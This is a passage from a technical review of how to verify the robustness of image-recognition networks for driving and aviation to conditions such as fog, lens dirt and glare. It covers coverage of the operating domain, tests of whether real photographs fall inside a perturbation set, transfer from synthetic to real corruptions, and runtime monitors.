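An analyst can model a spot of dirt at a known place on the lens by applying the haze formula inside the spot, with the colour of the dirt instead of the airlight, and leaving the other pixels unchanged. The result is linear in the spot's opacity, so a verifier can treat it like haze. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels, a spot 5 pixels wide has 784 possible positions, so checking them all takes 784 queries with one unknown each, which is feasible for a small network. Two spots have about 307,000 pairs of positions, which makes verification much harder.

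The bigger obstacle is knowing what dirt looks like to the camera. A particle on the lens is far out of focus, so the checklist gives its effects as defocused areas (row 916) and a virtual pattern on the sensor (row 917). An analyst would need photographs taken through dirty lenses to choose the shapes and colours. The lack of a verified set for lens dirt therefore seems to be due more to a lack of data and attention than to a limit of the verifiers.

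Glare is similar. The ODD can supply the sun's elevation and direction, which determine where the sun appears in the image for a given camera pose. The *Transformations Collection* includes a sun flare effect, with a note that glare size is the only parameter that matters much. An analyst could build a set from this effect, but would first have to show that it resembles the flare that the actual lens produces.

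The rows about changes over time are a separate problem, because sets of single images can't represent all of them. In row 137, the light changes so quickly that it disrupts the camera's exposure control. A set of overexposed and underexposed images can represent this for a network that processes each image separately. In row 121, the light pattern changes between images, so an algorithm fails to match consecutive ones. A perturbation set for this hazard would have to contain sequences of images. Even with one light level per image, a sequence of ten images has ten unknowns. Hu and colleagues were right to exclude such hazards from an experiment on single images, but the hazards still matter for the many driving systems that track objects over time.

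### Ranges smaller than the ODD's

Some proofs cover only a tiny part of a condition's range, such as the camera rotations of 0.00025 degrees in the MetaRoom benchmark. Small gaps can also matter when there are several parameters, because the covered shares multiply. The landing ODD has six pose parameters, so a proof that covers 90% of each range covers only 53% of the combinations of pose values (0.9⁶), and one that covers half of each range covers 1.6%.

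The omitted combinations are also likely to be the difficult ones. If the proof starts from a normal approach and extends outwards until the verifier fails, it leaves out the most distant, steepest and most steeply banked approaches that the ODD permits.

A narrow range can also change which network appears most robust. Hu and colleagues compared their human-tolerated ranges with those in CIFAR-10-C, a standard test collection that applies five preset strengths of each corruption. The collection covered a narrower range of JPEG compression than people tolerate. The network RLAT ranked first of seven on the collection's compressed images, with 99.1% accuracy. Over the human-tolerated range, its accuracy was 94.4% and it ranked fifth by loss of accuracy.

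These results come from tests rather than proofs. Besides covering different ranges, the two measures differ because the collection has more images with slight changes and its ranking uses accuracy on altered images instead of the loss relative to unaltered ones. Still, the example is a reason not to choose a network by its share of certified images over a small range, because another network may do better over the range the ODD requires.

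### Combinations of conditions

Proving a network safe under each of two conditions separately does not prove it safe when both occur together. The earlier network, with output y = x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) and reference image (0.5, 0.3), is safe while y is above 0. If a patch of glare brightens the first pixel by up to 0.2, the output stays at or above 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If a shadow instead darkens the second pixel by up to 0.2, the output also stays at or above 0.1. With both at full strength, the image is (0.7, 0.1) and the output is −0.1, which is unsafe.

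This image appeared earlier as an unrealistic counterexample from the pixel ball. No uniform change of light can produce it, but a shadow and a patch of glare together can. Whether a counterexample is realistic therefore depends on which conditions the ODD allows to occur together.

The checklist contains some combinations. Row 127 describes strong and weak light sources whose mixture exceeds the sensor's intensity range, and row 258 describes different types of particles in the air at once. Twelve conditions give 66 possible pairs and 220 groups of three, though not all make sense.

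Splitting makes combinations of parameters slow to verify. If a verifier needs 20 pieces for one parameter, it may need 20⁴ = 160,000 pieces per image for four. Ghalan and colleagues used 16 pieces for each of 133 camera poses and verified all 2,128 in a few minutes on one graphics processor, or roughly a tenth of a second per piece. At that rate, 160,000 pieces would take more than four hours for one image and about 25 days for all 133 poses.

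Several methods can reduce this cost:

- **Uneven splitting.** A verifier can split only the parameters that loosen the bounds. If one parameter needs 20 pieces and each of the other three needs 2, the total is 160.
- **Linked parameters.** If a camera's control rule determines both exposure time and gain from the light level, the set has one unknown instead of three.
- **Pairs only.** Four parameters form six pairs. At 400 pieces per pair, the total is 2,400, but the other two parameters stay fixed in each query, so the proof misses failures that need three or four conditions together.

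A simulator can also render several conditions in the same image. An analyst could blend a clear daytime image with a render of a foggy night, using a single strength. This takes little compute, but fog and darkness then always increase together, so the set contains no foggy day or clear night. To include these, the analyst can render all four cases (clear day, foggy day, clear night and foggy night) and allow every weighted average of them. The set is still linear, and it has only three free unknowns because the four weights must sum to 1. The number of renders doubles with each added condition, so four conditions require 16. As with the simple blend, a halfway mixture may look unlike any intermediate weather.

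Verifiers have already handled some combinations of changes that are easy to describe together, including rotation with shear, and brightness with pixel noise. Weather and camera movement are harder to describe together, because the haze at each pixel depends on the distance to the object shown there, and moving the camera changes which object that is. None of the sets in the table covers fog combined with a slipped camera mount.

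### Scenes that nobody photographed

Most of these proofs cover only changes to a single reference image. Suppose a verifier proves that a network detects the pedestrian in one photograph however much haze is added. The proof doesn't apply to another pedestrian, another street or the same pedestrian one step later. Repeating the proof for more photographs still leaves the scenes between them unproved.

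Ghalan and colleagues captured a reference image about every 14 metres along the arterial road in their study. At 20 miles per hour and five images per second, the car's network processes an image every 1.8 metres, so only about one in eight of the images on a lap can have its own proof, even if the car follows exactly the same line. The share would be far smaller on a real road with other traffic. Even 10,000 reference images are fewer than a camera produces in six minutes at 30 images per second.

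Some methods do not depend on single photographs. The runway controller of Santa Cruz and Shoukry takes its images from a formula for the runway, so one proof covers a continuous range of aircraft positions. SEVIN covers a region of road views produced by a trained generator. Both widen the range of scenes, but the first needs a scene simple enough to draw from a formula, and the second depends on what the generator has learned.

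For everything else, the analyst needs to know which parts of the ODD the reference images represent. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) proposes a way to connect the two. It describes the ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines a model of how the system's own vehicle may move, similar models for other road users, and a description of the environment, such as a highway with at least 500 lux of light. Logical rules exclude impossible cases, such as a car crossing a two-lane highway.

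A function then maps each scenario to the dataset images that show it, so an engineer can trace a scenario to its images or an image back to the ODD. Rabe proposes checking whether the dataset covers the ODD's scenarios ("completeness"), whether a scenario has a minimum number of images ("sufficient support"), and whether the distribution of images represents the ODD without bias. After these checks, engineers discard images that the ODD does not need and collect new ones for scenarios with too few.

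The same check would work for the reference images of a proof. Suppose an ODD distinguishes four road types, three traffic densities, four road surfaces and five light levels, which makes 240 scenarios. If a verified set covered all five light levels, it could replace part of the dataset, and the analyst would need photographs for only 48 scenarios. If the set doesn't contain the real images of dusk, however, this calculation would hide a gap in the data.

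Completeness is a weak requirement because each scenario is a category that contains endlessly many scenes. One photograph of a pedestrian crossing a city street can meet the requirement for its category, even though other pedestrians wear different clothes and walk in different places. Requiring a minimum number of images helps, but Rabe does not derive how many would be enough.

The proposal, a plan for a doctoral dissertation, is also untested. Rabe claims in the abstract that the method can make datasets substantially smaller while preserving performance, and plans to test this on three street-scene datasets, KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes.

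### Do researchers verify what is easy to encode?

These gaps support a criticism of the whole approach, that researchers verify the conditions that are easy to encode and leave out the others. In the table, changes with a short formula, such as haze, brightness and rotation, have several competing methods, while lens dirt has none. Mohapatra and colleagues certified large hue shifts, which have a simple formula but may not correspond to any operating condition. Ghalan and colleagues dropped rain because two fixed images could not represent it.

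Hu and colleagues made a similar selection in their count. They discarded 14 of the 45 transformations that matched a hazard because these had no continuous range. That requirement was reasonable for their method, but the lack of an adjustable strength in a library's implementation does not make the hazard less dangerous. Rabe finds a similar gap in a broader survey of development methods. Most research concentrates on training and verifying models, while specifying the operating domain and managing data receive much less attention.

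However, conditions that are easy to encode can also be important. Fog, darkness and a tilted camera would appear in almost any analysis of a driving system. Most of the hazards that Zendel and colleagues found in their image collections involved overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture or objects that hid one another. A brightness formula with clipping represents part of overexposure and underexposure. Occlusion boxes represent a small part of the ways objects hide one another, and none of the sets in the table represents lack of texture. The verified conditions therefore include important hazards, but they are not a fair sample of them.

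Incomplete coverage is a more serious problem when researchers verify only the easy part of a condition but keep its name. A reader can see that lens dirt is missing from a list of results, but a result for "low sun" looks complete although its set contains shade and no glare. Ghalan and colleagues state this limitation, but a safety engineer who sees only a table of certified conditions would miss it.

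Trying to verify a network on a set that covers only part of a condition can still reveal failures, as Brückner and Lomuscio's attempts did for blur. Developers can act on such failures.

But this reply defends verification as a way to search for faults, and ordinary testing can do much of that searching, including finding the most damaging fog strengths in the CARLA study. The reply also includes no argument for the value of a successful proof. A developer whose network passes for every haze fraction up to 0.2 has learned nothing about how it handles thicker haze or rain.

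In certain directions, some sets include more variation than occurs in reality, so a proof is stronger there than it needs to be. The CARLA study, for example, lets fog strength vary from pose to pose, so its highway certificates cover far more sequences than real weather would produce.

Extra images in a set do not make up for missing ones, though. A pixel ball of radius 8/255 contains many patterns of static that no sensor would produce, but not the same scene with every pixel darker by 0.05. Likewise, the extra sequences in the CARLA study's fog set do not include the lighter uniform fogs that the blend leaves out.

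## How can one tell whether real images lie inside a set?

To find out whether a set leaves out real images of its condition, an analyst has to compare it with photographs. Let x be the reference image and x′ a real image of the same scene with the condition present. The set contains x′ if some parameter value k in the allowed range satisfies

g(x, k) = x′.

A proof over the set is certain to hold for x′ only if this equation has a solution. It almost never does, because a difference of one grey level in a single pixel is enough to break the equality. Every photograph has its own sensor noise, and leaves and shadows move between exposures.

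### The remainder ball

The usual repair is to allow a small difference at every pixel. The set becomes

{ g(x, k) + r : k in its range, every |rᵢ| ≤ ρ },

where r is the remainder, the part of the real image that the formula misses. This puts a pixel ball of radius ρ around each image the formula can produce.

The two-pixel network illustrates the problem. Its reference values are 0.5 and 0.3, its output is y = x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − 0.5), and y must stay above 0. Suppose the first pixel shows an object 10 metres away and the second an object 100 metres away, in fog with a visibility of 200 metres and an airlight of 0.8. The haze fractions are 0.18 and 0.86, so the real foggy image is (0.554, 0.73). Uniform haze can only produce images of the form (0.5 + 0.3h, 0.3 + 0.5h).

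Because haze is linear in h, an analyst can check containment exactly by computing the range of h that fits each pixel and checking whether the ranges overlap. With ρ = 0.1, h must be at most 0.51 to fit the first pixel and at least 0.66 to fit the second, so the image lies outside the set. With ρ = 0.13, these limits become 0.61 and 0.60, so h = 0.605 fits both pixels and the image lies inside.

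Haze alone never lowers y below 0.3. A remainder of 0.13 can raise the first pixel and lower the second, lowering y to 0.04, so the remainder uses up nearly the whole safety margin and haze uses none. At ρ = 0.15 the proof would fail, even though y is 0.68 on the actual foggy image.

On a 32 by 32 colour image, the remainder also increases the number of unknowns from one to 3,073. A radius of 0.13 is 33/255, about four times the 8/255 that was already hard to certify in the competition.

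A better formula reduces the remainder. If the analyst supplies the distance for each pixel, one value of β reproduces both pixels of the example and ρ can be 0. A real photograph still has sensor noise. In good light, the limit that contains 99% of noisy images was about 8/255, and it can rise to about 12/255 because the reference image is also noisy. Even a perfect fog formula may therefore need a remainder large enough to make verification difficult.

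The analyst has to estimate ρ from photographs that were not used to choose the formula. If 30 independent test pairs all fit within ρ, the analyst can be 95% confident that at least 90% of further pairs from the same source will fit too. Raising that share to 99% takes about 300 pairs. A new road or camera is a different source, so it needs a new set of test pairs.

### Two criteria for learned sets

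Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, give two formal criteria for comparing a perturbation set with real images. They developed the criteria for generators, but both also make sense for other sets. Let S(x) be the set of images that a generator G produces from x and latent codes z of length at most ε.

- **Necessary subset.** For a real pair (x, x′), some image s in S(x) satisfies d(s, x′) ≤ δ, where d measures the difference between two images.
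- **Sufficient likelihood.** If codes are drawn at random within the limit ε, the average of p(x′ | z, x) is at least a chosen value λ. Here p(x′ | z, x) is the probability density that the model gives to x′ when the code is z.

The necessary-subset criterion requires the set to contain x′ to within some error. To check it, a program searches for the latent code that brings G's output closest to x′. Any code it finds gives an upper limit on the true error, so an imperfect search can overestimate the error but not underestimate it.

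A set of all possible images would meet this criterion with no error. Sufficient likelihood penalises such a set, because random codes would rarely produce anything like x′. Wong and Kolter want this property for generating training images. It can also reveal that a set is needlessly large, but it doesn't strengthen a proof, since a verifier treats rare and common images in the set alike.

A generator was tested on the Multi-Illumination dataset, which has about 1,000 scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings. No lighting counts as the unperturbed one, so the generator was trained on random pairs of photographs of the same scene. On 30 scenes kept out of training, the average approximation error was 0.006.

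If d is mean squared error, the example given in the definition, and pixel values run from 0 to 1, then 0.006 corresponds to a typical pixel difference of 0.077, or about 20/255. The largest difference in an image can't be smaller than the typical one, so a pixel ball that covers the remainder needs a radius of at least about 20/255 for an average pair. Containment depends on the worst pairs, and the average doesn't show how large their differences are.

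Wong and Kolter then trained networks to label each pixel with its material, such as fabric or paper. The table gives the share of pixels labelled correctly.

| Training images | Real changes of lighting | Worst generated lighting found |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting | 37.2% | 14.9% |
| Real photographs under all lightings | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| Random generated lightings | 41.5% | 24.7% |
| Worst-case generated lightings | 41.7% | 35.4% |

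The network that did best on the generated set was not the best on real photographs, partly because the last column measures the worst case and the middle column measures the average. Still, an analyst who chose a network by its result on the set would have picked one that scored 3.5 percentage points below the best under real lighting.

For another network, randomised smoothing guaranteed correct labels for 12.4% of pixels at code lengths up to 7.35. Half of the lighting changes have codes within that length, so Wong and Kolter describe this as certifying robustness to 50% of lighting perturbations. But the guarantee applies to the generated versions of those changes, and the real photographs differ from them by the part of the change that the generator does not reproduce.

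An experiment by Wong and Kolter with computer-made corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs shows how a limit on the code's length can exclude whole conditions. Defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression have short codes, while fog, frost and snow have long ones. According to Wong and Kolter, a limit of 5 keeps all of the first three and excludes the three weather conditions. Their best certified accuracy at a limit of 3.9 was 39.4%, and they certified nothing at 10.2. The 39.4% figure therefore covers blur and compression but no fog or snow.

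### Why pairs of photographs are hard to get

All these checks need a clear image and a changed image of the same scene. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) seems ideal for this. It contains 4,006 Swiss driving images, divided almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow, each paired with a clear daytime image from approximately the same viewpoint.

The two images come from separate drives along the same route, and Sakaridis and colleagues matched them by satellite position. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sideways difference of half a metre between the drives shifts a parked car 10 metres away by 50 pixels in the image. Where white paint at 0.8 lines up with asphalt at 0.2, the misalignment alone leaves a remainder of 0.6. Some cars also appear in only one of the two images. The camera was in front of the windscreen in clear weather and at night but behind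 it in fog, rain and snow, so in the fog, rain and snow pairs only one image was taken through glass.

If a foggy image from such a pair lies outside the set, the fog formula may be wrong, or the difference may come from the viewpoint, the traffic or the glass. A remainder large enough to cover all these differences would make the formula irrelevant. The differences are not a problem for ACDC's own purpose, which is to train and test networks that label street scenes. The clear image lets human annotators identify objects that the fog or darkness hides.

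Testing a set against ACDC would also cover only part of each condition. Sakaridis and colleagues kept the stretches where the condition was intense and avoided combinations such as fog at night. A set could therefore contain every foggy image in ACDC and still exclude images of thin fog.

A fixed roadside camera would give much better pairs. The analyst could photograph the same view at the same hour on clear and foggy days, mask the vehicles, and measure visibility next to the camera. The visibility measurement is valuable because the analyst can otherwise choose any k that fits when testing containment. In the two-pixel example, the best fit was a haze fraction of about 0.6 at both distances, although the actual fractions were 0.18 at one distance and 0.86 at the other. Taking k from the measured visibility would have exposed the error.

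Some studies compare statistics instead of pairs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting networks, adjusts its synthetic rain and snow using labelled photographs of real weather. It uses two appearance statistics for each, and every synthetic strength must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values.

This guards against absurd images by checking whether the synthetic images look like typical real ones, but a proof needs the real images to lie among the synthetic ones. A single medium-strength snow effect could pass even if nearly all real snow lay outside the set. The percentile rule also excludes the most extreme tenth at each end, which may include the weather that matters most for a safety analysis.

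### Does the network react in the same way?

Another test checks whether the modelled condition affects the network's output in the same way as the real one. It can catch problems that a pixel comparison misses. In the two-pixel example, the best-fitting haze matches the photograph to within 0.13 at each pixel, but the network outputs 0.42 for the haze and 0.68 for the photograph. The fog formula that Ghalan and colleagues rejected failed in the same way.

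Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, made equal response a requirement for a driverless regional train. The network in question marks the pixels that belong to the track. Its average overlap with the correct marking has to be nearly the same on real and synthetic images:

|score on real images − score on synthetic images| ≤ a threshold fixed in advance.

They consider this insufficient on its own because the result depends heavily on which images are in the two collections. They therefore also compare the network's activations, the values its artificial neurons take as it processes an image. The distributions of these values on real and synthetic images must differ by no more than a second threshold. A team of safety, AI and railway experts has to set both thresholds.

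Equal averages can hide different errors. A detector could lose the track on bends in real fog and in front of bright skies in synthetic fog, yet score the same on both. Comparing outputs pair by pair would reveal this, but it again requires good pairs.

The result also holds only for the network tested. A network that ignored its input would respond equally to everything, and retraining can make a network sensitive to a detail it used to ignore. Equal response can therefore support the use of a set, but it can't replace containment. If x′ lies outside the set, a proof about the set doesn't apply to it, however similar the network's responses to the tested images were.

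### Do results on synthetic changes carry over?

A weaker hope is that networks that withstand synthetic changes also tend to withstand natural ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested this on 204 classifiers in 213 conditions. A more accurate network usually does better on any test, so they measured effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy on changed images minus the accuracy predicted from its score on ordinary images.

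On this measure, robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of a standard test set. The correlation was −0.05 for robustness to attacks within pixel balls. Robustness to some single corruptions, including brightness and blur, predicted robustness to natural changes better than the average across corruptions did, but training on those corruptions did not make networks substantially more robust to new datasets.

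These results concern classifiers from 2020, and ImageNetV2 contains new photographs rather than images of bad weather. The results are good evidence against treating robustness as one general ability, but they provide little evidence about whether performance in synthetic fog predicts performance in real fog.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) studies weather directly by comparing how networks trained to label street scenes in clear weather score on 15 synthetic corruptions and on ACDC.

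| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, though they warn that this doesn't hold for every condition. This conclusion is too generous because they correlate raw scores without removing the effect of general network quality, so part of the 0.759 may only reflect that better networks do better everywhere. The frost corruption, a semi-transparent picture of ice, also predicts performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog does, which is another reason for caution. The weak match for night is less surprising, since the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

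*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern in nearly the same words, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation. It even treats the weak correlations for fog and brightness as support for using synthetic images. *CrowdCC* (2026) states that its appearance check doesn't establish whether robustness rankings carry over to natural weather.

Even a perfect correlation between networks' scores on synthetic and real images would not show that the real images lie inside the set. Suppose three networks score 70, 60 and 50 on synthetic fog and 40, 30 and 20 on real fog. The correlation is 1, so synthetic fog ranks the networks correctly, but it overstates each network's performance on real fog by 30 points.

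### Checking the conditions during operation

Once a system is in use, software called a runtime monitor can check whether the assumptions behind its assurance still hold. A study from April 2026 by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compares three kinds on a network that finds runways during landing:

- An ODD monitor checks the aircraft's measured position and orientation against the six pose ranges of the landing ODD.
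- A distribution monitor checks whether an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges are normal for the training images.
- A model-scope monitor checks whether values inside the network resemble those from its correct detections.

The network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. With all three monitors active, errors on accepted images fell to 10.5% of the total, but the monitors also rejected images that the network had handled correctly, which made up 31.1% of the total. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too high for a safety-critical system.

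They then altered the images with blur, fog, brightness and noise, leaving the recorded pose (position and orientation) unchanged. The ODD monitor could not detect any of these changes because it checks only the pose. The data contain no weather measurements for it to check. The written ODD requires clear daylight without fog, so a foggy image can violate the ODD and still pass the monitor.

The distribution monitor does look at the image, with mixed results. All figures in the table are shares of all images in that row.

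| Altered images | Network wrong | Wrong and rejected | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 19.9% | 58.7% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% |
| Noise, strong | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% |

It rejects every image with strong noise but misses most of the errors under frosted blur. An image can have normal values for all four summary numbers and still look nothing like the training data.

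Measuring more conditions would improve the ODD monitor. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) shows how to automate the comparison even for an ODD with complicated rules. The tool takes the ODD and a description of the current situation, both written in YAML, and translates them into logical formulas. The solver Z3 then checks whether all the formulas can be true at once.

In their parking example, the ODD requires a space longer than 12 metres on a curve. It excludes any space that has a puddle or snow and also lies on the hard shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The current space is 13 metres long, on a curve, covered in snow and on the hard shoulder. Z3 finds that the formulas contradict each other, so the situation is outside the ODD. The same method can also be used without a current situation to reveal contradictions among the ODD's own rules.

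Rafie and colleagues compared the translated formulas with the expected text in 145 tests. They also checked up to 5,000 situations against ODDs with 6 and 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. The logical step is therefore reliable and practical. But Z3 takes "snow_covered" as given, so a sensor or network must first establish whether it is true. If that network uses the same camera, the conditions that degrade the image may also cause errors in the check.

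### Inside the ODD, outside the verified set

Even if every measurement is correct and the solver confirms that the vehicle is inside its ODD, the current image can lie outside every verified set. Each set contains only the images that one formula produces from one reference image, and countless other images can satisfy an ODD entry such as "visibility above 200 metres".

A monitor could check directly whether a live image lies inside the set. For a train on a fixed route, it could store clear reference images taken along the track, pick the nearest one, and calculate which haze fractions bring each of its pixels within ρ of the matching pixel in the live image. If one fraction works for every pixel, the proof applies to the live image. This calculation takes little enough computation to run on every image.

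Such a monitor would give a guarantee if someone had verified the set, including its remainder ball, but it would accept very few images. A worker beside the track changes the pixels there by far more than ρ, so the monitor would reject the images in which the network has something important to detect. It would also reject images taken half a metre from the stored camera position.

### Searching for conditions that nobody listed

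Every method so far starts from a named condition. Schnitzer and colleagues derive their list for the train from the ODD and the system's specification. The list contains sensor noise, lighting, weather, partial occlusion, geometric changes, and dust, droplets or defects on the lens. They acknowledge that it is hard to show that such a list is complete.

They therefore add a search, which they call counterfactual analysis, for unknown conditions that make the network perform worse. The images found this way form a separate test collection, and the network's score on it must reach a threshold fixed in advance.

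A poor search makes this requirement easier to meet. If the team finds only mild problems, the collection is easy and the network passes. One remedy is to test the search. A safety engineer could remove lens dirt from the list without telling the team, put some photographs taken through a dirty lens among the recordings, and see whether the team finds them. If the team misses a condition already known to matter, its search provides little assurance about unknown ones.

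Monitors can supply candidates for the search. Images that the distribution monitor rejects, or that no parameter value can match closely, are worth examining even when the network handled them correctly. If many of them share a cause, such as insects on the lens in summer, the analyst can add that cause to the hazard list and collect photographs of it. The new condition needs its own formula, range and containment test before a proof can cover it.
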